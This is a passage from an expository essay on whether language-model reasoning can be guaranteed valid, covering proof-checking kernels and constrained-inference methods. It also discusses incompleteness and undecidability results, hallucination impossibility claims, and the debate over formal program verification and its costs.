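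The same thing happens if someone deletes modus_ponens from the miniature kernel. The user can still assume "service → eligible" and "service". They can also assume the rule itself, written as "if service → eligible, and service, then eligible". They then have three theorems but no function that derives "eligible" from them. Adding a fourth assumption, that the conclusion follows from the other three, doesn't help, because the kernel still lacks the few lines of code that perform the step.

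Isabelle stores modus ponens as a statement, so people can add the rules of a new logic without programming each one. It still needs an operation built into its kernel to apply these stored rules, which it does by matching the conclusion of one to a premise of another. A system can therefore keep most of its rules as data if its code carries out at least one.

Instructing a language model to draw only valid conclusions is like adding another line to Achilles's notebook. The instruction may well improve the model's reasoning, but it does not stop the software from printing an invalid step if the model produces one.

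A kernel would not convince the Tortoise. The argument that modus_ponens is sound uses modus ponens itself when it moves from the truth of "if P then Q" and P to the truth of Q, so anyone who rejects the rule will reject the argument too. Ana doesn't have to answer someone who refuses to draw any conclusions, because she only needs a system that draws the right ones.

### Three ways to bind a language model to rules

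Researchers have tried to control the reasoning of language models by restricting the premises a model can use, restricting the conclusions it can write, or grading its reasoning afterwards.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, restrict the premises of each step to statements from a numbered list. Their method, selection-inference, divides each step between two language models. The selection model receives the question and the list, and outputs the numbers of the statements to use. Software copies those statements to the inference model, which generates a conclusion from them without access to the question. The conclusion joins the list, and the process repeats. After each step, another model judges whether the latest conclusion answers the question. If the system reaches a set number of steps without an answer, it replies "Unknown".

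Because the selection model can output only numbers, it cannot add a premise of its own. On school science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, a model that wrote its proof and answer together made up facts in 60 per cent of problems. Selection-inference made up facts in none of these problems, and in 1 per cent of an easier set without the irrelevant statements. Creswell and Shanahan attribute the 1 per cent to badly formatted output, which a filter could catch.

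They also say that they cannot guarantee that each step is correct. The inference model can write anything, as if modus_ponens checked where its inputs came from and then returned whatever a language model wrote. With another model steering the search towards promising chains, the system got 99.4 per cent of one-step logic problems right, but only 63.4 per cent of five-step ones.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes LogicGuide, which restricts the conclusions a language model can write. The model first writes the premises of a problem in a formal language. When it is about to draw an inference, it writes a marker that turns on the restriction. A theorem prover called Peano then lists every statement that follows in one step from the statements already there, and the software allows only text that matches an item on the list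 until the model closes the marked passage. The model still chooses which valid inference to make, so it controls the direction of the argument.

With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from guessing to about 80 per cent correct on a set of true-or-false logic problems. On 60 problems about which actions were permitted when managing people's calendars, GPT-3 improved from 61.6 to 80.0 per cent. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model, did worse on the true-or-false set with the guide than without it, because it often gave the same relation different names when it formalized the premises. These models are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still informative. The model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 per cent of solutions, mostly because it had left out a "not" when writing the premises. More often, a mistake in formalizing the premises left the model unable to derive anything.

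The restriction doesn't apply to the text between the marked passages or to the final answer. When no further inferences were available, the models declined to answer in 78 per cent of cases and answered anyway in the rest. In one problem with deliberately strange premises, GPT-3.5 Turbo validly derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. It then wrote that this contradicted Sam's being a snake, and gave up on the question. A developer could extend the restriction to the final answer by taking it directly from what Peano had proved.

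Poesia and colleagues also used the guide to select training data. LLaMA 13B barely improved when they trained it on its own unguided solutions that had reached the right answer, because many correct answers to true-or-false questions are lucky guesses. When they trained it only on solutions that Peano had certified, it reached 86 per cent accuracy on new problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained in a similar way, improved from 52.5 to 65 per cent on questions from real admissions tests, which it answered without the guide. The reasoning behind those answers is not guaranteed to be valid, because nothing restricted the steps the model could write.

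*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for proof-carrying reasoning with large language models, grades a model's reasoning after the model has written it. The model must state the premises, rule and conclusion of each step in a fixed format, with figures for how often the statement holds and how confident one can be in it. A separate reasoning program then works out which conclusions the rules allow and scores the model's conclusion by how closely it matches one of them.

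The scoring is lenient in places. The two figures are worth up to 25 points each, and five other items, including the subject of the conclusion, are worth 5 points each. A conclusion about the wrong subject therefore loses only 5 of 75 points if everything else is right. Some of the rules are also not valid in the sense used here. For example, the system can infer "birds are black", with reduced confidence, from "ravens are black" and "ravens are birds", so even a perfect score would not show that a conclusion had to be true if its premises were.

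Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of small models, on 100 two-step problems. In many settings, fewer than a fifth of the answers passed, even when the pass mark was fairly low. They had trained each model on only 100 examples, so the results are weak evidence of what larger models could do. The format may be more useful than the scores, because if every step states its premises, rule and conclusion, a developer can replace the grading program with one that rejects any step that does not exactly match a sound rule.

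### What any such mechanism must provide

A mechanism that guarantees valid inference needs at least the following:

- A language with exact meaning. The kernel compares symbols, so "eligible" has to stand for the same thing throughout. LLaMA 13B's inconsistent names show what happens otherwise: the matching fails, and valid arguments are lost along with invalid ones.
- Rules that somebody has shown to be sound. For the miniature kernel this took one paragraph. A real system may have dozens of rules, some of them complicated, and one bad rule is enough to spoil the guarantee.
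- No other route to a conclusion. If a model can write its final answer freely after a series of certified steps, the user has no assurance that the answer follows from them. The system should present as proved only what the kernel has accepted.
- Checking that always ends. A search for a proof may go on for ever, but a finished proof has a limited number of steps. A developer can also set a time limit, provided that the checker rejects whatever it has not finished checking. This will lose some valid proofs, but it won't let an invalid one through.
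- A visible list of assumptions. The last theorem in Flyspeck's main HOL Light session did not state the Kepler conjecture outright. It stated that the conjecture holds if two other results do, and Hales's team had to prove those separately. Isabelle can accept theorems from outside programs, but it keeps track of every result that depends on them. In Ana's case, line 5 lists "service" among the assumptions, so she can see that the answer depends on her having worked there for a year, and she can check her start date.

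## The view that the guarantee is impossible

A kernel can reject every invalid step and still leave many questions unanswered. Some people conclude from famous theorems about the limits of logic that guaranteed reasoning is impossible, and newer theorems about AI systems seem to support that conclusion. Each of these theorems rules something out, but not all of them rule out the guarantee.

### Gödel and Turing

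Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, in which a program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows one of the rules, and therefore whether a list of statements is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first incompleteness theorem with J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. If a formal system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then it can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language.

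Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also describe proofs. For a system F, he constructed a statement G for which F proves that G is true if and only if F has no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that F can reproduce, so F would also prove that G has a proof. It would follow in F that G is false, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which is exactly the condition for G to be true. (To show that F cannot disprove G either, one needs a slightly stronger assumption or Rosser's more complicated statement.)

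Logicians call a system like F "incomplete", but if it uses first-order logic, it can still derive everything that follows from its axioms. G does not follow from them, because there are cases, containing extra objects besides the ordinary whole numbers, in which all the axioms are true and G is false. A kernel that accepts only valid inferences should therefore leave G unproved, just as it should not accept a conclusion about which car Elizabeth owns when the premises leave that open.

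The theorem limits how many questions a system can settle, but it does not show that a sound system can derive a falsehood. It can hardly show that programs cannot check proofs, since it applies only to systems whose proofs a program can check.

The theorem shows that G cannot be proved in F, not that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can add G to F as an axiom, although the enlarged system will have an unprovable statement of its own. The theorem also does not apply to some useful theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, the arithmetic of real numbers with both, and Euclidean geometry. In each of these, a program can determine whether any given statement is true. Rules about medical leave mostly need sums and comparisons of dates and amounts, so they may well fit inside such a theory.

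Alan Turing's theorem shows that no program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program would ever stop on that input, if the report must come after finitely many steps. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when its input is its own code. D loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P does not. When D receives its own code as input, H's report about D is therefore wrong.

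Every attempt at H therefore gives a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case. But it is easy to write a program that never gives a wrong answer. It can run P for an hour, report "it stops" if P has stopped, and otherwise report "I don't know".

### Turing's remark about infallible machines

Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was defending the idea of intelligent machines against an objection, although out of context the remark sounds like an early statement that guaranteed reasoning is impossible.

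The objection relied on theorems showing that, for certain logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulae from the unprovable ones. A machine built to do so must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and other people overlook the mistakes and give them another chance. If people also allowed the machine occasional wrong answers, it would not have to leave questions unanswered. He added that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine can display if nobody claims it is infallible.

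Turing assumed that a machine can avoid wrong answers by sometimes giving none. He objected that a machine required to do this would be a poor mathematician. His objection gives some reason to accept fallible reasoning, but it does not show that a guarantee is impossible.

He was also considering a single machine that both searches for an answer and announces it. If a kernel checks a language model's proofs, developers can let the model try risky ideas and still keep bad results from the user, although the model and kernel together still cannot settle every formula.

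### A program that defeats any trusted system

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is more directly about AI, and it covers users' trust as well as the system's answers. They call a system accurate if it always either answers correctly or abstains. If the system works partly at random, every answer it could give must be correct. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. That assumption may rest on a proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken. A human-level system has some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve.

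Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that is accurate and trusted is not human-level. Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program always stops. For any system A that attempts this task, they construct a program that A cannot judge. In its simplest form, which assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question, it looks like this:

```
Gödel_program:
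1   run A on the code of Gödel_program
2   if A answers "it always stops":
3       loop for ever
4   otherwise:
5       stop
```

Line 1 queries A about the program itself, using a standard technique that gives a program access to its own code. Lines 2 and 3 make the program run forever if A predicts that it will stop, and lines 4 and 5 make it stop if A gives any other answer.

| A's reply | What the program does | Result for A |
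|---|---|---|
| "It always stops" | loops for ever | wrong answer |
| "It does not always stop" | stops | wrong answer |
| "Don't know" | stops | no mistake, but no answer |

An accurate system therefore has to abstain. A person who trusts A can do better:

1. A is accurate. (assumption)
2. If A answered "it always stops", the program would loop for ever and the answer would be wrong.
3. So A does not give that answer. (from 1 and 2)
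4. So the program reaches line 5 and stops.

The person has solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

Step 3 depends on the assumption that A is accurate. Without it, the person can prove only that if A is accurate, the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this conditional as a lemma, and a system able to write proofs could prove it too, because the argument is short and needs only the program's code. The person's advantage over A is therefore an extra premise, not a better inference. If the premise is false, the advantage may disappear. An inaccurate A might answer "it always stops", in which case the program would loop forever and the person would have derived a false conclusion by valid steps.

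Developers could try building a new system, A2, that has everything in A plus the premise that A is accurate. A2 can go through the four steps and solve Gödel_program, which still runs the old A. But somebody can write a new version of the program that runs A2, and A2 cannot solve that one. Panigrahy and Sharan make this point themselves, and it applies to every later system built this way.

If the developers instead give A the premise that A, including this premise, is accurate, A goes through the four steps and answers "it always stops". The program then loops forever, so by using the premise, A has made it false.

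A second system that assumes A is accurate could also solve Gödel_program, so the outsider in this argument does not have to be human. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made the much bolder claim that Gödel's theorem shows human minds have mathematical insights that machines cannot have. A central objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan say their goal is different, and they do not argue that human reasoning is better in general.

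The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random or sometimes never finish. The program now takes two inputs, another program P and a complete record of a run of A. It checks that the record is a genuine run of A judging P and ends with the verdict that P always stops. If either check fails, the program stops. Otherwise it runs P on the same two inputs and returns "Not" followed by P's output. If A is accurate, it approves only programs that always stop, so this program always stops too. But suppose some run of A approved this program. If the program were given its own code and the record of that run, it would call itself for ever, and the approval would be wrong. So an accurate A cannot approve the program on any run, however improbable.

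A similar construction works for almost any question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One of the paper's examples is whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. For this version, A must finish on every input, and running A must not itself count as the harmful behaviour.

### Answering with probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider requiring calibrated probabilities instead of certainty. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "it stops" with a probability above zero, the program's real chance of stopping is within 25 percentage points of that probability. The same applies to "it does not stop", and the system may still abstain.

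To defeat such a system, they write a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times and estimates how often it answers "it stops". The program loops for ever if the estimate is above half and stops if it is below half. The estimate falls on the correct side of half at least 99 per cent of the time. If the system answers "it stops" on 80 per cent of runs, the program stops at most 1 per cent of the time, although calibration requires at least 55 per cent. If the system answers "it stops" on 20 per cent of runs, the program stops at least 99 per cent of the time, so the system is wrong in the other direction. At exactly 50 per cent, the estimation will probably never finish, so the program stops at most a tenth of the time.

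A calibrated system can therefore never answer "it stops", so the program stops at least 99 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that the system is calibrated can prove this. The theorem therefore still applies when the system is required to give probabilities instead of certain answers.

The result's practical importance is less clear. Panigrahy and Sharan describe it as worst-case and say that a system subject to it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful. Gödel_program does the opposite of whatever the system predicts, and very few people need an answer about such a program. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that programs which call the system judging them may become plausible once systems are general-purpose. A software agent might, for example, consult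 the same model that reviews its code, but it would cause this problem only if it also acted against the model's verdict.

The theorem does refute a vendor's combined claim that a system is accurate, that customers can rely on its accuracy, and that it can solve anything a person can provably solve. A vendor can promise the first two without contradicting the theorem if the vendor also says that the system will sometimes reply "I don't know".

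### Whether a system can certify itself

A user who accepts that the system will sometimes give no answer still needs a reason to believe the answers it does give. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to having the system prove its own reliability. It shows that a consistent formal system containing enough elementary arithmetic (slightly more than the first theorem requires) cannot prove its own consistency.

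The reason is similar to the argument about Gödel_program. The proof that a consistent F does not prove G is simple enough to carry out in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G by modus ponens, but a consistent F cannot prove G.

Users also want more than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. They want to know that whatever F proves is true. F cannot express this as a single statement, because Tarski showed that no formula in F's language can define which of that language's statements are true. F can express it only for one statement at a time, in the form "if F proves P, then P". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that F can prove a statement of this form only when it can already prove P. Suppose a company's leave rules were axioms of F, and Ana wanted to know in advance that if F ever proves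 her job is safe, then it is safe. F could prove this only if it could already prove that her job is safe.

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, applies these theorems to AI systems that grow over time. Majumdar concludes that enlarging a system always leaves some statements it cannot settle, and that a system cannot in general verify its own reasoning without moving to a substantially stronger theory. Both conclusions assume that the reasoning part of the system is a consistent formal theory. A language model that contradicts itself does not meet that condition, so the result applies more naturally to systems designed to guarantee valid inference than to ordinary language models.

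But even without the second theorem, a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent. As the example of the empty warehouse showed, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A user therefore could not tell from such a proof whether the system that produced it was consistent.

### Proofs in a stronger system

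The theorem does not rule out proving F consistent by other means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is possible for many theories. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. That theory has a principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Gentzen used induction along a much longer ordering, in which an item can have infinitely many others before it. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this longer form of induction works, because if it could, it could also prove its own consistency.

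Someone who doubts the consistency of Peano arithmetic may doubt Gentzen's principle just as much. Proving the principle safe would require further assumptions, which they could also question. A stronger system therefore can't satisfy someone who wants to be certain of everything at once.

Most people have narrower worries than whether reasoning in general can be trusted. The soundness proof for the two-function kernel in Ana's case took a paragraph of ordinary reasoning about truth, which the kernel itself could not have expressed. That paragraph could reassure someone who suspected a mistake in modus_ponens, because they doubted only that rule. Mathematicians can also prove soundness for larger systems, usually from principles they already use elsewhere. The proof still depends on assumptions, but fewer people doubt those, and that is probably enough for a question about medical leave.

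### Justifying deduction by deduction

The worry also applies to reasoning more basic than arithmetic. Philosophers have long struggled to justify induction in the everyday sense of reasoning from past cases to new ones. Arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is itself an induction. Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that deduction has analogous problems, although many philosophers had assumed that it needed no justification or was easy to justify. The usual argument for modus ponens, like the soundness proof for the miniature kernel, uses modus ponens itself.

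Haack made the circle look worse by inventing a bad rule, "modus morons", which takes "if P then Q" together with Q and returns P. This is the backwards argument that Ana must have a year's service because she is eligible. Yet a person who uses the rule can apparently justify it in the same way:

1. Suppose that "if P then Q" is true and that Q is true.
2. Then the following holds: if "if P then Q" is true, Q is true. (Q is true anyway.)
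3. By the meaning of "if", whenever P is true, the statement in line 2 holds.
4. So P is true. (from lines 3 and 2, by modus morons)

Classical logic accepts lines 2 and 3, and only line 4 uses the bad rule. If a circular argument can establish modus ponens, it is hard to see why this one cannot also establish modus morons.

*Deviant Rules* tries to separate the two cases with methods from natural deduction, a style of formal proof. Haack replied in *The Grounds of Logic*, more than forty years after her original paper, that she had never thought modus morons a good rule. Her challenge was to explain what makes it worse than modus ponens.

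An obvious answer is that modus morons can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as it does if Ana is eligible for some other reason. A person can see this without using modus morons, but only by using ordinary reasoning, so the example will not persuade someone who rejects ordinary reasoning altogether.

*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) instead treats logic as a means to an end, so asking whether a logic is justified makes sense only once someone has said what they want from it. A person who relies on a system's answers wants to avoid being led from true premises to false conclusions. Modus ponens serves that purpose, unlike modus morons. The argument for this still uses deduction, but it explains why Ana should care which rule the system follows.

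The circularity applies to human reasoners as much as to machines. A lawyer who works through Ana's case by hand also relies on modus ponens, as does a statistician who estimates how often a language model is wrong. The circularity does show that "guaranteed" has to mean guaranteed by rules that people already accept, since neither a machine nor a person can give a guarantee that rests on no assumptions.

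### Claims that language models must produce falsehoods

Several papers argue that language models will always hallucinate. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). According to the summary in Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the paper represents the truth as a computable function, one a computer could calculate, that gives the right output for every question. A model hallucinates wherever its output differs from the function's. Since no language model can learn every computable function, every model will hallucinate for some possible version of the truth.

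A numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions can illustrate such a proof. The "truth" is defined so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong. The construction resembles Turing's program D, which was also built to contradict a prediction.

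But the definition counts any difference from the right answer as a hallucination. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model replies "I don't know", that counts as a hallucination, even though the model has asserted nothing false. If abstentions don't count as errors, the result limits how many questions a model can answer but doesn't show that it must assert falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues reply along these lines, pointing out that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. It could answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their own lower bound on errors does not cover such a model, because it is not built to imitate its training text. The reply leaves open how a more useful model would know when to abstain. A system with a kernel abstains unless the kernel has accepted a proof, but a language model on its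 own has to judge its own uncertainty and can get that wrong.

Other results differ because they start from different assumptions. According to Karpowicz, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough, while Wu and colleagues (2024) show that a model cannot learn to avoid hallucination from its training data alone. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training set is incomplete. If that summary is right, the argument seems to confuse two meanings of "incomplete". A training set is incomplete when it lacks information, whereas a formal system is incomplete in Gödel's sense when it can neither prove nor disprove some statement.

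Karpowicz's theorem concerns how a model combines information internally. It treats parts of the model as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. When the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their contributions can have four properties at once: reporting the information truthfully, adding no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, keeping every relevant part involved, and giving the best answer the information supports.

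A model can gain unearned confidence when it combines scores from its different parts. Suppose, in a simplified case, that two parts each give a particular next word odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Language models add such scores, which here multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The extra confidence may be justified if the two parts had independent evidence, but not if both were repeating the same training document.

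Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem does not show that every model or every query must fail. An overconfident answer can still be correct, and the amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into parts.

The paper's example also shows how much depends on the demand for a good answer. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a 15 per cent cut in tariffs. It could say only that it has no information about the outcome, which is true but leaves out the information it has. Or it could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz counts this last reply as truthful and as using the available knowledge. Its drawback is that users may find it unsatisfying,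 which matters little to someone who wants only correct inferences.

The paper even offers some support for a checking mechanism. If someone outside the model decides what counts as evidence, a checker can test from the answer and the evidence alone whether the answer stays within what the evidence entails. Karpowicz proves under what conditions a computer can run this test. As with any check that steps are valid, an answer that passes can still be false.

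### Questions that take too long

Time is a more ordinary obstacle. Even an argument that uses only "and", "or" and "not" to connect 100 separate statements has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of true and false. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods solve many problems of this size quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them.

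Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of their theorem for limited time, which concerns whether a given program stops within T steps. This question is always decidable, because one can run the program for T steps. They write a program that runs A on this question about itself. If A answers "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops for ever. If A answered "no" with more than a few steps to spare, the program would stop within the limit and the answer would be wrong. So an accurate A has to abstain or take almost T steps, about as long as running the program would have taken. If T is a billion billion and the computer performs a billion steps a second, that is around 32 years. But someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within T steps.

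Like Gödel_program, this is an artificial case. The delays users experience are more likely to come from ordinary searches that grow too large. A kernel avoids searching because it only checks finished proofs, but a person or program still has to find them, and the shortest proof may be too long to check.

A system with a time limit can still be guaranteed to reason only validly, but it will leave some questions unanswered and may answer others too late. If Ana has to apply for leave by Friday, a proof that arrives on Monday is no use to her. How often this happens depends on the subject and the quality of the search. Developers can't derive the frequency from a theorem, so they would have to measure it on the questions their users ask.

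## The view that the guarantee is unnecessary

It seems odd to demand guaranteed valid reasoning from a machine that answers questions about medical leave when people already trust their liberty and their lives to fallible reasoners, with safeguards against their mistakes. If Ana took her question to a lawyer, she would have no proof that the lawyer reasons validly, and lawyers sometimes don't. But a colleague may spot a mistake, the employer's lawyer has an incentive to look for one, and a tribunal can overrule both lawyers. Similarly, hospitals rely on second opinions, engineers make bridges stronger than their calculations require, and mathematicians send papers to referees.

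On this view a system only has to be reliable enough for its use. The best argument for it is that a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. Ana loses her job whether the system took an invalid step or had the wrong start date for her. Suppose that 21 answers in every 1,000 are wrong, 20 because of false premises and one because of an invalid step. A perfect kernel would reduce the 21 to 20. If spending the same money on checking dates and documents halved the errors from false premises, 11 would remain. These figures are invented, and reasoning errors played a much larger part in the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. But a buyer who wants fewer wrong answers should still ask which kind of error is cheapest to remove.

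Fallible checks are also more reliable in combination. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, independently of one another, only one error in a thousand gets past all three.

C. A. R. Hoare was one of the founders of program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification. According to Communications of the ACM, he partly withdrew his original vision in 1995 and wrote that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve.

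### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

The classic statement of this position is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that even mathematicians do not get their confidence from formal logic. A mathematician tells a colleague about a new proof and, if the colleague finds it interesting and plausible, writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. Readers put the proof in their own words, generalize it, and use the theorem in other work. If this goes well for long enough, the community regards the theorem as true, although almost nobody writes out a formal derivation.

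Mathematicians can miss errors when they check each other's proofs. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's error. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. In both cases, other mathematicians dealt with the problem without help from formal logic.

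De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would get no such treatment because nobody would want to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The proof contains no idea that anyone could explain to a friend or use elsewhere, and the programmer must either believe the message blindly or not at all. Programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version may not carry over to another that differs by one line.

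De Millo and colleagues feared that blind belief in verification would make programs less safe. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. They thought engineers had a more mature attitude, since engineers build bridges and power stations to be reliable but never take "reliable" to mean "perfect".

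This is a largely accurate description of mathematics, but the process can be much slower than the story of the four colours suggests. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues (2024) describe one such case in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*. Noel Baker published a theorem about complex functions in 1970, and about half a century later Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the proof. Lasse Rempe and David Sixsmith then showed that Baker's method could not repair the proof, because a key step relied on a false statement. By then other mathematicians had used the theorem, and some had adapted the faulty method to prove other results. Rempe and Sixsmith rescued some of those results, but others, and Baker's theorem itself, became open questions again.

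In the same article, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. Another contributor, the mathematician Efim Zelmanov, says that if a computer approved a proof but he could see no big ideas in it, he would keep thinking about the problem. For him, the purpose of a proof is understanding. That is a good reason for mathematicians to value proofs they can read, but Ana only needs to know whether she can take medical leave.

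The social process also depends on attention, which most conclusions never receive. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and say that most are ignored. A machine's answer to Ana will get even less attention. Nobody will discuss it in a seminar or generalize it, and she may be the only person who reads it. The argument against unread proofs therefore applies at least as strongly to unread reasoning in ordinary language. The case for a mechanical check is stronger when no community will correct the reasoning.

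Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, reply that people do not need to read a proof if they have good reason to trust the checker. They repeat W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison with compilers. Nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a program, and people trust the compiler because so many have used it. In the same way, the social process can focus on one checker and the statements it checks, instead of on every line of every proof.

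In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, Lamport praises some of the paper's observations but objects to the choice it offered between a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters defended. He admits there were quite a few of those supporters. Someone can prove part of a program correct and still test it, handle errors and have people review it. The Euclid designers' mistake was to treat a proof as a reason to remove the other safeguards.

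### A proof and the machine that runs it

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. A proof can establish that an algorithm is correct, but only experience can show whether a particular computer will behave as expected, because that depends on its hardware. He concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

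The soundness proof for the miniature kernel, for example, did not cover the memory chip in Ana's laptop. If a fault in the chip changes "error" to "job kept" on the screen, Ana gets the wrong answer even though the proof about the rules is still correct.

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a goal that nobody in the field had. Fetzer answered that he had found it in the work of Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. The passages by Hoare collected in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* give some support to both sides. In one, Hoare says that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle establish all the consequences of running it. In another, he makes a small exception for the physical machine when he says he expects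 that, once someone has proved the program, compiler and hardware design correct, confidence will be limited only by "the reliability of the electronics".

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) pointed out that every use of mathematics in the physical world leaves a gap between the model and the thing it represents. An engineer proves something about a model of a bridge, then relies on evidence that the real bridge resembles the model. Proofs about programs have the same gap. The model should not be confused with the machine, but it is still worth using, and models of computers are unusually good because people designed the computers to fit them.

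Fetzer's point defeats any claim to absolute certainty. It does not help the case for tests and reviews, because tests also run on physical machines and reviewers think with physical brains. Ana's laptop may have a faulty chip whether or not somebody has proved the kernel's rules sound, but with the proof she no longer has to worry about errors in the rules.

### What a machine-checked proof costs

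A stronger objection to formal proof is that it takes too much work. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet verified a working system, and they thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. Later successes still took a lot of work. In 2013 fifteen people published a machine-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about symmetry. Their proof ran to more than 150,000 lines, compared with 255 pages for the original.

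The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein says that line counts give a poor idea of labour. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025), he recorded how long he took to write formal proofs for four of his own research projects. He was a beginner when he started the first.

| Subject | Machine-checked proof | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Building any rearrangement of a list from a fixed pattern of swaps | 2,150 lines in HOL Light | two weeks |
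| How hard a certain attack on encryption becomes as the keys grow | 9,951 lines in HOL Light | three and a half weeks |
| The speed of a method for finding greatest common divisors | a 3,711-line script that prints the proofs | 3.7 weeks, including earlier versions |
| Correcting errors in coded messages | 3,632 lines in Lean, then 9,317 in HOL Light | 15 days, then 12 days |

These periods add up to about thirteen weeks. The rest of the work on the four projects took at least a year, so the formal proofs added at most about a quarter to the time. The true share is probably smaller, since Bernstein was also doing other things in those weeks. Many of the lines took little effort because he copied them or had a script write them.

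The work on coded messages also shows what the effort can achieve. Bernstein, who checks his writing two or three times, posted that paper in March 2022. In August a reader, Hovav Shacham, asked how he had obtained one of the steps. The step was wrong, and a lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) was false. Bernstein replaced it with a longer argument, and the following summer he had two proof assistants check the new version. The social process did expose the error, but Shacham's question came five months after publication, and only because he happened to look closely.

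Changing a formal proof was also easier than De Millo and colleagues had feared. When Bernstein wanted a slightly different theorem, he could copy the old proof, adjust it and recheck it by computer, which took much less time than rechecking by hand. His example involves mathematical theorems, though, and proofs about large programs may be harder to change.

Bernstein has two other recent papers without machine-checked proofs, and he estimates that each would need a few months of work on background mathematics that the proof assistants' libraries lack. He does not claim that every proof is now practical to check by machine, and he warns against generalizing from one person. His subjects suit the method because their definitions are already exact, whereas someone formalizing a hospital's policies would first have to decide what the policies mean.

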